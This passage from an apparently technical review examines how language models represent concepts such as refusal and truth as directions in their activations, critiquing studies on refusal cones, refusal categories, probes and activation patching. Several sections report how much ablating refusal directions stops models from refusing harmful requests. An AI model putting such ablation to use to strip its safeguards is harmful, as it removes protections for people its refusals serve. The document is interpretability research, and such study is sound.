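Ablating one direction can affect another even when the two are perpendicular. If $r$ is perpendicular to $v$, ablating $v$ leaves the component along $r$ unchanged at that layer, because $r^\top(h - vv^\top h) = r^\top h$. But it changes the activation that later layers process, which can change the component along $r$ in those layers. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means and found that ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

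They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one doesn't change the cosine between the activations and the other at any layer. By adding a penalty for violations, they found several refusal directions that barely affected the difference in means or one another, though each new direction was less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions at once had a greater effect, and ablating four or more had a greater effect than ablating the difference in means. Combining differences in means from several layers gave no such improvement.

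### How many directions control requires

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the number of directions beyond which using more gives no further control, whether by addition or ablation. They extracted subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions from 200 pairs of examples in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

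For refusals of harmful requests, one direction did almost as well as five. This is compatible with a five-dimensional cone, in which many directions work and any one of them is enough. Different estimators also gave directions that worked about equally well. The exception was principal component analysis, which didn't give reliable control in Llama, perhaps because it discarded the shift the pairs had in common.

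Five directions weren't enough to suppress refusals when the models had been instructed to refuse everything. Ablating them had little effect in Llama, and in Qwen it changed the refusals but often made the text incoherent. The subspaces extracted from harmful requests also did little to suppress these refusals. Wang and colleagues conclude that refusal in general contexts has a much richer geometry.

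The choice of token may explain part of this difference. The texts for general refusal included the model's reply, so their last token came after the refusal, whereas the harmful and harmless requests had no reply yet. A vector that records a refusal already in the text may not affect the decision to refuse. The five directions may also have been the wrong ones. If so, the result is little evidence of how many directions the behaviour requires.

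*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports a similar contrast between refusals of harmful requests and over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request. The over-refusal activations needed more principal components to explain 80% of their variance. But this variance includes differences in topic and wording, so the larger number may only reflect more varied prompts. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) describes a way to find a refusal subspace in seconds, but leaves open how the subspaces from different methods are related.

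### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models refuse for reasons other than harm. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a difference in means for each of 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six categories concerned safety or content policy, two concerned things the model can't do, two concerned incomplete or ambiguous requests, and one was over-refusal.

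In Gemma, most pairs of category directions had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and content policy and one for missing capabilities and unclear requests. Each direction came from only 32 prompts per class, so noise may have lowered the cosines. Ten of the categories also shared a pool of harmless prompts, which tends to raise the cosines. Neither effect is likely to have produced such sensible clusters.

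Adding almost any of the directions had the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together, which Joad and colleagues compare to turning a single control knob. However, their main results come from steering strengths at which the models refused nearly everything, which leaves little room for the directions to differ. In Gemma, every direction led to refusal of at least 92% of the requests the model should decline and at least 93% of the harmless ones. They report that some of the non-safety directions took effect more gradually but followed the same trade-off. The clearest exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen, which left both refusal rates at about 50%, the same as without steering.

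The directions differed more in the style of refusal they produced. Directions from requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it isn't human, directions from incomplete requests made it briefly express confusion, and some of the safety directions made it warn about harm or illegality.

Ablation showed much larger differences. The table gives the share of refused prompts that the model no longer refused after ablation of one direction, on a test pool covering many kinds of refusal:

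| Model | Median of 11 single-category directions | Best single-category direction | Direction from a mixture of all categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 6.5% | 73.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama 3 | 19.5% | 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 2 | 1.3% | 14.1% | 81.1% |

A shared component could explain why addition and ablation gave such different results. If the directions have a pairwise cosine of 0.5, each has a cosine of 0.71 with a shared vector. A strong enough addition makes up for the imperfect alignment, but ablating one direction removes only half of the shared component. The mean of 11 such directions has a cosine of 0.96 with the shared vector, so ablating the mean removes 92% of the shared component. A direction extracted from a mixture of categories should be close to that mean. This doesn't explain why some single-category directions did so much better than others, or why the over-refusal direction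 was the best in Qwen but changed only 4% of refusals in Gemma.

Joad and colleagues also argue that refusal has further components. They report that ablating the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% in the non-safety categories. That result is hard to reconcile with the pooled test, where the same direction changed only 2% to 14% of refusals, so the size of these further components is uncertain.

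The team used sparse autoencoders to look for separate parts. These rebuild each activation from a few of the many features they have learned without labels. For each category, the team selected the ten features whose activity differed most between prompts the model correctly refused and prompts it correctly answered. A small core of features appeared across categories, while many others, such as features for legal disclaimers, appeared in only one or a few. The combined features for each category had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.97 with that category's direction.

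Steering with these features usually increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, as steering with the original directions had. But steering with the features for assistance with crime made Llama refuse 98% of harmless requests and only 59% of harmful ones, so the trade-off isn't always the same.

The overlap supports a shared core with category-specific parts, though this may hold only late in the model's processing. Joad and colleagues read the features just before the model's reply, when different reasons for refusing may already have led to the same decision. They cite Zhang and Sun (2026), who separated a direction for detecting harm from one for carrying out the refusal. Features at an earlier token or layer might overlap less.

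### Proposals for other concepts

*From Directions to Cones* (2025) extends the idea of concept cones to truth. It tests cones of one to five dimensions in five Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models and measures how often an intervention switches the model's answer. In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the rate stayed near 100% at every dimension. Because the rate was so close to its maximum, we can't tell from it whether some vectors were much weaker than others.

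Truth is also a good example of a subspace that isn't a cone. Poulis and colleagues separated a general truth direction, $t$, from a direction $p$ that reverses under negation. The difference between true and false statements is roughly $t + p$ for affirmative sentences and $t - p$ for negated ones. Adding $p$ would make affirmative sentences look truer and negated ones look falser, so neither $p$ nor $-p$ belongs in a cone for truth. If $t$ and $p$ have the same length, a dataset of affirmative sentences and a dataset of negated ones will yield perpendicular directions, even with unlimited data.

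Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, represent a concept as a distribution of vectors. For each of 16 concepts, such as birds or towns, they had GPT-4o write 5,000 texts with the concept and 5,000 without it. They then trained 1,000 logistic probes, each on a separate draw of 1,000 texts of each kind. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to the resulting vectors, treating the coordinates as independent, and drew new concept vectors from it.

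The spread of these vectors may be mostly sampling noise, because all the probes are trained on texts from the same pool. If so, training each probe on twice as many texts should roughly halve the variance, but variation between aspects of the concept would remain. A Gaussian with independent coordinates also can't describe most subspaces, because it leaves out correlations between coordinates. Zhao and colleagues found that their sampled vectors steered models towards joyful film reviews better than a single probe or a difference in means did, while keeping the text fluent. Averaging 1,000 noisy probes could explain much of the gain over a single probe, even if the concept has only one direction.

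Conceptors are another way to keep several dimensions. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues pool the activations from both ends of a concept, such as positive and negative sentiment, and compute $R$, the average of $hh^\top$. The conceptor is

$$C = R\,(R + \alpha^{-2}I)^{-1},$$

where $\alpha$ controls how much it keeps. It multiplies the component along each principal direction of $R$ by $\sigma/(\sigma + \alpha^{-2})$, where $\sigma$ is the mean squared activation along that direction. Strong directions pass through almost unchanged and weak ones shrink towards zero. Steering then replaces $h$ with a multiple of $Ch$ or with a mixture of $h$ and $Ch$.

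Because $C(-h) = -Ch$, a conceptor treats both ends of a concept alike. A political conceptor can make politics more prominent in an answer, but it does not by itself push the answer left or right. In a multiple-choice test, Gemma-2-2B already favoured left-leaning answers, and a political conceptor raised the probability it gave them from 0.64 to 0.80. The model also stopped choosing neutral answers.

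On 500 open-ended prompts, outputs steered with the conceptor scored higher for sentiment than unsteered outputs 68% of the time, compared with 56% for the additive methods. But the additive vectors also came from both ends of the concept, so the test doesn't compare conceptors with ordinary steering from negative to positive.

The sum of a conceptor's scaling factors gives an effective dimension, but this is weak evidence about the dimension of the concept. In the Gemma models, the sum was 196 to 198 for sentiment, political leaning and depression, which mostly reflects the number of sentences used. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used 200 sentences per concept, so the sum could not exceed 200, and with $\alpha = 10$ any direction with a mean square well above 0.01 counts almost fully.

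A different proposal keeps concepts as single directions but lets them overlap. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ perpendicular directions, while a model may represent many more concepts, so their directions may overlap. Making an answer more formal might also make it longer for one prompt and more polite for another. The ideal change therefore differs between prompts, and Gao and colleagues call it the axis of a cylinder. A fixed steering vector has a part along this axis and a part perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular part may help or hinder the concept, depending on the prompt.

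Some of this geometry is true by definition, since any vector has a part along a chosen axis and a part perpendicular to it. Experiments can test whether the perpendicular part matters. Gao and colleagues steered Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat towards 100 concepts and gradually removed the part of the steering vector perpendicular to each prompt's axis. The concept then appeared only at higher steering strengths, whereas removing that part should have made no difference if only the part along the axis mattered. The outputs also stayed coherent at higher strengths, but this may be because the vectors were shorter.

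They also tested whether prompts with similar axes respond to steering at similar strengths, and found a correlation of −0.034. They take this as evidence that the helpful part of the perpendicular plane can't be predicted from the axis. The support is modest, because noise in measuring when the concept first appears could also hide a relationship. If the hypothesis is right, though, two directions for the same concept could have the same average effect but succeed on different prompts, even if the concept has only one dimension.

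### How one direction can look like a cone

An optimiser instructed to find several working directions may find them even if the model reads only one. Suppose a model refuses when its activation along $u$ exceeds a threshold. We can choose $n$ perpendicular basis vectors that each have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $u$. Every vector in their cone then has a cosine of at least $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $u$:

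| Dimensions of the cone | Lowest cosine with $u$ | Share of the reading removed by ablating the weakest vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 20% |

Suppose the model refuses only when the reading is at least 85% of its usual value. Then ablating any vector in the five-dimensional cone prevents refusal, and adding enough of any such vector causes it. The cone therefore passes both of Wollschläger and colleagues' tests, even though the model uses a single direction. As in their results, the basis vectors have the weakest effects, which weaken further as dimensions are added. The same reasoning applies to cones for truth.

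Their training procedure makes this explanation more plausible. They used the difference in means to generate the target responses for the optimised vectors, so training favoured vectors that imitate that one direction's effect. They acknowledge that using the same target responses for every direction may have limited their ability to find fully distinct mechanisms.

The representationally independent directions are harder to explain this way. If two vectors worked only through $u$, ablating one should usually change whatever later layers compute from $u$, including any part of it that lies along the other vector. However, the optimisation explicitly penalised such changes, and only at the last token. The greater effect of ablating four directions together is less convincing evidence against this explanation, because the difference in means may be imperfectly aligned with $u$. If their cosine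 were 0.8, ablating the difference in means would remove 64% of the reading, while ablating four vectors from the five-dimensional cone would remove 80%.

The ablation condition also limits how separate the mechanisms can be. If a prompt triggered two mechanisms that could each cause a refusal alone, the model would still refuse after ablating one. So for prompts on which ablating either direction stops the refusal, the model must combine their contributions before it refuses.

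Combining the directions with mixed signs could show how the model uses them together. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ are equally effective at causing refusals and the model responds only to the component along $u$, their effects cancel in $b_1 - b_2$, so adding that vector to a harmless prompt should do nothing. If the model instead responds to the length of the change within the plane, as in the earlier example of code-writing vectors, $b_1 - b_2$ should cause refusals about as readily as $b_1$.

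## Which direction the model uses

A model uses a direction for a behaviour if its activations vary along that direction when it processes ordinary text, and later layers respond to that variation in a way that changes the behaviour. For a truth direction, the behaviour should be one in which truth matters, such as judging whether a statement is correct.

We can write both conditions as one product. Take two texts that differ in the concept, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between their activations. An interchange, also called activation patching, runs the model on one text but gives the activation the other text's component along a unit vector $\hat u$:

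$$h' = h + (\hat u^\top \Delta)\,\hat u .$$

If $g$ again contains the behaviour's sensitivity to each coordinate, the interchange changes the behaviour by about

$$(g^\top \hat u)\,(\hat u^\top \Delta).$$

The factor $\hat u^\top\Delta$ is the natural variation along the direction, and $g^\top\hat u$ is the response of later layers. Reading a concept requires only the variation. Steering requires only the response, because the researcher chooses how much to add. Three coordinates of an activation could differ as follows:

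| Coordinate | Natural difference between texts | Sensitivity of the behaviour | Readable | Steers | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 4 | 0 | Yes | No | No |
| C | 0 | 2 | No | Yes | No |

A probe can read the concept from direction B, but later layers don't use that direction. Adding a vector along direction C changes the model's behaviour, but no ordinary text changes it in this way. So neither an accurate probe nor any one of the many equally effective steering vectors necessarily points along a direction the model uses.

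### Readout weights and encoding patterns

The best probe can even put weight on a coordinate that contains no information about the concept. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain this with two channels of a brain recording. One channel contains the signal of interest $s$ plus a distractor $d$, such as the heartbeat, and the other contains only the distractor:

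$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d .$$

The best classifier computes $x_1 - x_2 = (s + d) - d = s$, so its weights are (1, −1). It gives $x_2$ as much weight as $x_1$, even though $x_2$ doesn't contain the signal. Suppose $s$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability and $d$ has a standard deviation of 3. The first channel alone then gives 63% accuracy, while the difference between the channels gives 100%. The weight on $x_2$ helps recover the signal by cancelling $d$, but it isn't evidence that $x_2$ encodes the signal.

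Haufe and colleagues therefore distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a signal, from a pattern, the vector along which the signal changes the data. A filter $w$ has the pattern

$$a \propto \Sigma_x w,$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of the data. In the example,

$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 9 \\ 9 & 9 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

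which correctly places the signal in the first channel alone.

For concept directions, Fisher's discriminant is a filter and the difference in means is its pattern. Multiplying the discriminant $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ by the total covariance gives

$$\left(\Sigma + \tfrac14\delta\delta^\top\right)\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \left(1 + \tfrac14\,\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta\right)\delta ,$$

which is a multiple of $\delta$. A low cosine between a probe and a difference in means may therefore only reflect that one is a filter and the other a pattern.

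The model may use both directions. Earlier layers write the concept into the activations along the pattern, and later layers read it with a filter, which may cancel distractors. If later layers compute $x_1 - x_2$, an interchange along either (1, 0) or (1, −1) transfers the whole signal between two texts with the same distractor. If later layers read only $x_1$, an interchange along (1, −1) has half the effect of one along (1, 0). An intervention can therefore distinguish these cases. The probe's accuracy can't, because it doesn't depend on what later layers read.

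Accuracy also doesn't show how much a concept shapes the activations. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the speech model wav2vec2 that identified speakers with 94.5% accuracy and speech sounds with 70.3%. They point out that these accuracies don't show which kind of information contributes more to the activations. They therefore predicted the activations from labelled features such as speaker and speech sound, and measured how much the error grew when they left one out. This measures how much of the natural variation in the activations each feature accounts for, but they note that it can't establish what role the information plays in the model's computation.

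### An early comparison of probes

The best-known evidence that difference-in-means directions are closer to what a model uses comes from interventions that Marks and Tegmark reported in *The Geometry of Truth*. They extracted truth directions from statements about cities and number comparisons, then tested them on Spanish-to-English translations. They added the direction to the activations for false translations, subtracted it for true ones, and measured how far the model's answer moved towards the opposite label. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "true" as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse.

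In LLaMA-2-13B, the average effect over four training datasets and both kinds of change was 0.72 for the difference in means and 0.24 for logistic regression. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the averages were 0.83 and 0.79. The probes classified the translations about equally well, so one could not have predicted the large gap in the smaller model from their accuracy. Marks and Tegmark suggest that logistic regression finds a direction tilted away from the truth direction because the tilt reduces interference from other features.

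Part of the gap may come from the length of the vectors. The team scaled each vector so that adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one, as measured by the vector's own probe. For the difference in means, this gives $\delta$, the full difference between the two averages. For logistic regression, it gives only the component of $\delta$ along the probe's weights. If the cosine between $\delta$ and the weights is 0.3, the logistic vector is only 0.3 times as long as $\delta$.

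A direction from another dataset makes the results harder to interpret. Marks and Tegmark computed this direction as the difference in means between probable and improbable texts. It classified truth worse than chance on some datasets, yet its average effect on the translations was 0.62 in the 13B model and 0.48 in the 70B model. Truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 for these translations, so a vector that represents probability could change the answers without representing truth.

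### The patching illusion

An interchange can give a false positive even though it uses only natural differences between texts. The direction $\hat v = (0, 1, 1)/\sqrt2$ combines B and C from the table of coordinates above, neither of which the model uses. Since the texts differ by 4 along B and not at all along C, an interchange along $\hat v$ moves both coordinates by 2. The behaviour has a sensitivity of 2 to C, so it changes by 4, as much as it would after an interchange along A.

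*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) described this illusion with a similar three-neuron network. The direction combines a part that varies but has no effect with a dormant part that has an effect but doesn't vary. The interchange turns variation in the first part into movement along the dormant part.

Makelov and colleagues propose two checks. The first is to drop the part that has no effect and repeat the interchange. In the example, this leaves only C, which is the same in both texts, so the effect disappears. An effect that survived would have been evidence against an illusion. The second check is to measure how much the activations vary along each part, which would show that C is dormant.

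How often this explains real results is disputed. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, mention a disagreement over one case that Makelov and colleagues attribute to a dormant pathway. They propose a more general reference, which is to copy the other text's entire activation. This requires no training and therefore transfers only what the model itself computed. They prove that, to first order, the effects of interchanges along perpendicular parts add up to the effect of copying the whole activation. In the example:

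| Part exchanged | Effect on the behaviour |
|---|---|
| A | 4 |
| (B + C)/√2 | 4 |
| (B − C)/√2 | −4 |
| Whole activation | 4 |

A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the behaviour back.

Such excesses are common when researchers train a direction to have a large effect. In distributed alignment search, for example, they train a direction so that an interchange along it makes the model give the other text's answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz applied this method to film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, at the last activation before the output. The learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. When they trained directions to match the effect of replacing the input, instead of rewarding larger effects, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. The largest effect therefore isn't the best evidence that the model uses a direction. The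 same caution applies to other vectors trained for their effect on the output, including those that form refusal cones.

### Taking a truth probe apart

A truth direction may contain parts that the model uses and others that only help to classify statements. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for these parts in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer deceptively, showed it factual statements and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". Their probe, a general truth direction, separated true from false statements at layer 20 with an AUROC of 0.98.

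The team broke the activations down into 16,384 sparse autoencoder features and ranked them by probe alignment and by model sensitivity. Probe alignment was $|w^\top d_i|$, where $w$ is the probe direction and $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. Model sensitivity was the average size of the gradient of the True/False answer with respect to the feature's activity. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common. This overlap is small, but it is larger than the fewer than one shared feature expected by chance.

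They then removed sets of features and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing 54 features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only on the probe's list and 1% for random features. But the effect depends on the number of features, so the fairest comparison uses sets of equal size:

| What the team removed | Answers flipped |
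|---|---|
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's score, counting their activity | 17.6% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features to which the model is most sensitive | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |

Neither ranking works well alone because both ignore how active a feature is. Removing a feature with activity $f_i$ changes the answer by about $f_i$ times the model's sensitivity to it. A rarely active feature therefore has little effect, even if it aligns closely with the probe or the model is very sensitive to it. Sixteen features chosen with activity taken into account had almost the same effect as the whole direction. So the direction does affect the answers, but the features most aligned with it are a poor guide to how it does so.

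The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller in a stricter test, in which Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on one half of the statements and removed them on the other. Removing shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%. The random features are also a weak control, because most sparse autoencoder features are inactive on any given text, so removing 16 at random changes almost nothing. Random features matched for activity would be better.

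It is also unclear whether the shared features represent truth. Before any intervention, the model answered "True" to 89% of 800 statements. Removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Features that only make the model more likely to answer "True" could produce much the same result. If the features represent truth, removing them should also reduce the difference between the model's answers to true and false statements.

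The team left logistic regression out of the main experiment because its most important features changed with the strength of the penalty on large weights. Probes trained with no penalty and with a strong one shared only about 4 of their top 30 features, although training accuracy was at least 98% in both cases.

### Why the most stable direction may not drive behaviour

The model may not use what the directions from different stimulus sets have in common. Experiments on learning from examples in the prompt show why. If a prompt contains pairs such as "hot → cold" and "big → small", the model can learn from them to produce antonyms. Some of its attention heads carry information about this task to the position where the model answers.

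*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) uses two methods to select attention heads in four Llama and Qwen models. The prompts covered seven relations, including antonyms, causes and plurals, in three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple choice. The function vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads that did most to restore the correct answer when their activations were copied into a scrambled prompt. The concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads whose activations were most similar for the same relation across formats.

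The two methods identified almost entirely different heads. In every model, the top five had none in common and the top 20 had at most four. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts, while those from similar formats had an average cosine of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B. Concept vectors, by contrast, grouped mainly by relation. Copying activations from one format into another still identified the function-vector heads, so finding them doesn't depend on testing within a single format.

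Opiełka and colleagues then steered the models on prompts that mixed examples of two tasks. In one case, Llama 3.1 70B saw examples of antonyms followed by examples of French translation, then had to continue from "salty". Without steering, it favoured the French translation. The antonym vectors changed the next token as follows:

| Prompts used to extract the vector | Largest increase with the function vector | Largest increase with the concept vector |
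|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended French | Start of a French antonym, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | Opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The broader results were similar to this example. Function vectors usually had a stronger effect when the extraction and test formats matched, and concept vectors had more consistent effects when the formats differed. But concept vectors had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation.

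The more stable direction does not necessarily have the larger effect, because the model has to produce different outputs in different formats, such as a word for an open-ended prompt and a bracket and a letter for a multiple-choice one. Components close to the output therefore have to carry information about the format. Suppose the activations for antonyms are (1, 3, 0) in one format and (1, 0, 3) in the other, where the first coordinate represents the relation and the other two prepare the answer in each format. The vectors share only the first coordinate, so their cosine similarity is 0.1. If later layers respond only to the coordinates that prepare the answer, the shared part has no effect. Averaging over many formats would make the direction more stable but remove the parts that produce the behaviour.

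Opiełka and colleagues suggest two possible roles for the stable heads. They may detect the relation and pass it on to the heads that carry out the task, in which case the model uses both directions at different stages. Or they may belong to a backup circuit that normally has little effect, in which case the model mainly uses the function vectors.

The shared part is sometimes the more effective one. In Xing and colleagues' emotion experiments, only the part shared across sources had much effect on the model's answers. Their test required the same kind of output each time, the name of an emotion. Whether the shared part drives behaviour may depend on how much the required output varies.

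### Separate circuits for encoding and writing

A model may also represent a concept without expressing it in the next token. For example, it can recognise a toxic quotation in a harassment report and continue the report politely. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trace which internal features contribute to a probe's score and which contribute to the next token. They trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, then removed features that appeared in only one of the two traces or in both. The results for two of the concepts in Gemma-2-2B were:

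| Features removed | Change in toxicity score | Next tokens changed (toxicity) | Change in truthfulness score | Next tokens changed (truthfulness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the probe's trace | −60% | 0% | −29% | 25% |
| Only in the next token's trace | −1% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| In both traces | −64% | 38% | −93% | 67% |

Across the four concepts, removing features found only in the next token's trace changed 92% to 100% of tokens but barely changed the probe scores. For toxicity, encoding the concept and choosing the next token look largely separate. Truthfulness depends much more on features found in both the probe's trace and the next token's trace, so a truth probe may be closer to what the model uses when it generates text. The truthfulness result is less clear in Llama-3.2-1B, where removing the features found only in the truth probe's trace changed neither the score nor the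 token.

Some of the separation follows from how Palit and colleagues chose the features. A feature absent from the probe's trace should have little effect on the probe's score, and removing the features that support a token should often change that token. The comparison also lacks a control that removes an equal number of random features.

The effect on a single token is also a narrow test of whether the model uses a concept. A model's toxicity representation could affect whether it criticises a remark several sentences later without changing the next token. The results therefore show that some features behind the probe have little immediate effect on the output, but the model may still use the concept.

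The traces also show which features the probes rely on. One of the most informative features for truthfulness responded strongly to geographic names, probably because many of the false statements placed cities in the wrong countries. The most informative feature for sentiment was about equally active on positive and negative film reviews, so it seems to detect the type of text rather than its sentiment. A truth direction derived from statements on another topic might lack the geographic feature and so point a different way, even if the model used the rest of the direction in the same way.

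### Testing which extraction is better

Suppose two stimulus sets give the truth directions $\hat u_A$ and $\hat u_B$, and we want to know which is closer to what the model uses. We should test both on a third set with a different format and different topics, so that neither has an advantage. We should also choose the layer and any other settings before we see the results.

Interventions should keep activations within their natural range. For each pair of true and false statements, we can swap the component along a direction between the two and compare the effect with that of copying the whole activation at the same place. A direction that produces 80% of the whole activation's effect is a better candidate for the one the model uses than a direction that produces 20%, but one that produces 300% should be checked for the patching illusion. For ablation, replacing the component with its average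 over ordinary texts is safer than setting it to zero, because zero may be an unusual value.

Tests of a direction should cover more than one behaviour. A truth direction should affect whether the model answers "true" or "false", which of two claims it chooses, and whether it corrects a user's mistake. The tests should also vary the answer words and their order. If a direction raises the probability of "true" but has no effect when the options are "A" and "B", it probably represents the answer word rather than truth.

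Random controls should match the concept directions in length and in how much activations naturally vary along them. Ordinary random vectors are too easy to beat because activations hardly vary along most of them. Differences in means computed from shuffled labels, like those in Pandey's comparison of cosines, are a better control. If a concept direction has no special effect, it has a 1 in 20 chance of beating all 19 such controls. Directions for related concepts are also useful controls. For example, a truth direction should do better than a direction for probable text on statements where truth and probability conflict.

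We can also test directly whether the differences between the extractions matter by exchanging the component along $\hat u_A - \hat u_B$. Because $\hat u_A$ and $\hat u_B$ have the same length, their sum and difference are perpendicular, and to first order the effects of exchanging the components along each add up. If exchanging the component along the difference has no effect, the sum accounts for the combined effect of the two directions, and there is no reason to prefer either to their average. If it has an effect, the directions from the two stimulus sets differ in a way that matters to the model's behaviour. One direction may then be better for every behaviour, or each may be better for some.
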